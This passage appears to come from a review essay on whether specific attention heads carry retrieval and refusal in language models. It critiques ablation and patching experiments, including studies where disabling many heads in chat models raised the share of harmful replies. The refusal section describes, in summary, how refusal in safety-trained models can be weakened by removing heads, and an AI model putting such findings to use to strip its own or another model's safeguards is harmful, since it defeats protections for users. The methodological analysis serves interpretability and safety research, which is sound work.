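Gema and colleagues use the term "mean ablation", but they replaced the heads' queries, not their outputs. They gave each head its average query, so where it attended no longer depended on the question. The head still copied from the text, but with its attention spread roughly evenly over the positions. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these heads to select the right passage, but it didn't test what happens when their outputs carry no information about the text.

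The paper's software notes mention setting the queries to zero instead. The difference could matter for heads that normally attend to the sink. An average query may still match the sink's nearly fixed key, while a zero query makes the head copy a mixture of the whole text into the residual stream. Later layers may rarely have received such a mixture in training. Treating random heads the same way caused little harm, so this disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages would settle whether it does.

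Patching ranks individual heads differently from LOCOS. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, Gema and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with the needle missing or scrambled and inserted one head's output from the original prompt. They ranked the heads by how far this shifted the model towards the right answer. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma 3 12B, were also in the top ten for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that the LOCOS heads matter as a group.

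The heads' location is another reason to question what they do. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so they might only be passing on an answer that earlier components had already computed. LOCOS measures direct contributions to the output, which tend to be larger in late layers, but patching also identified the upper layers.

The evidence supports a specific loss of retrieval better than a general breakdown, but it does not yet show that retrieval takes place in the 50 heads.

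### Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) that a single head mattered greatly for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older chat model. Later results make it doubtful that this is true of chat models in general.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four chat models with 784 or 1,024 heads each. Disabling a moderate number of heads substantially increased the share of replies that an automatic judge classified as harmful. Despite the title, some experiments disabled up to 200 heads, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. A loss of refusal after so many removals would be weak evidence about whether refusal is localised.

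They also selected heads separately for each of 50 requests and measured the effect on the same requests. Some heads were selected for every request, which suggests a common core. But to show that one fixed set supports refusal in general, an experimenter would have to choose the set using some requests and test it on others.

The way Huang and colleagues scored replies makes the effects of larger removals hard to interpret. In one model, Qwen 7B Chat, the share of replies expressing uncertainty about what the user meant rose from 0% with 50 heads disabled to 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. The researchers say that these replies may reflect uncertainty or incoherence, and do not necessarily mean that the model had become safe again. With around 200 heads disabled, replies also became too short or incoherent to be useful.

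A judge that checks only for harmful content would count a vague reply as safe. If 46% of replies are vague, the harmful share can't exceed 54%, even if the model has stopped refusing. A general breakdown in the model's replies can therefore hide a loss of refusal. An evaluation needs to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately, and to check that the model still answers harmless requests normally.

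Huang and colleagues propose randomly disabling heads during training so that the model can't rely on any small group of them. They report that this spreads refusal over more heads and makes refusal more robust, while the model remains generally useful. This fits Li and Janson's expectation that dropout makes functions harder to localise. It also suggests that where refusal is located depends partly on training, so two models that refuse equally often may depend on very different numbers of heads.

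In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) disabled up to 20 heads in each of three chat models, one of which Huang and colleagues had also studied. This changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model. However, they had chosen the heads by where the heads attend, not by their effect on refusal.

These findings may not contradict each other. Heads that attend to relevant text are not always the ones that matter, as Rivière and Trott found for words with several meanings. Other heads may compensate for the loss of a small group, and training may affect how concentrated refusal is. Testing several methods of choosing heads on the same model would show which explanation is right.

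To test whether the proposed heads are sufficient for refusal, an experimenter could record their outputs on a request that the model refuses, then copy those outputs into the model's run on a harmless question, such as one about cooking. If the model then declined to answer but still wrote coherently, the heads would carry a signal that can trigger refusal. They might not detect harm themselves, though, because they could be relaying a signal computed in earlier layers.

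### The three functions compared

In the table, "open" marks a question that the evidence above leaves unsettled.

| Test | In-context learning | Retrieval from long text | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the chosen heads matter more than random ones? | Function-vector heads do for tasks with examples. Induction heads do for the token-loss difference in larger models. | Yes, for both literal copying and retrieval by meaning | Open: large effects in some experiments and almost none in another |
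| Does the loss persist under other replacement values? | Yes, for accuracy on tasks with examples | Open: LOCOS changed the heads' queries, not their outputs | Open |
| Do other functions survive? | Partly: removing function-vector heads also harms the prediction of ordinary text | Yes, for short factual questions and sums | Open: many removals make replies vague or incoherent |
| Do heads overlap or compensate? | The two kinds of head have correlated scores. Whether they can replace each other is open. | Several heads share the work. Compensation is open. | Open, but training appears able to spread the function over more heads |
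| Can the heads produce the function? | Function vectors can specify the task, but the rest of the model performs it | Open: patching single heads mostly favours different heads from LOCOS | Open |
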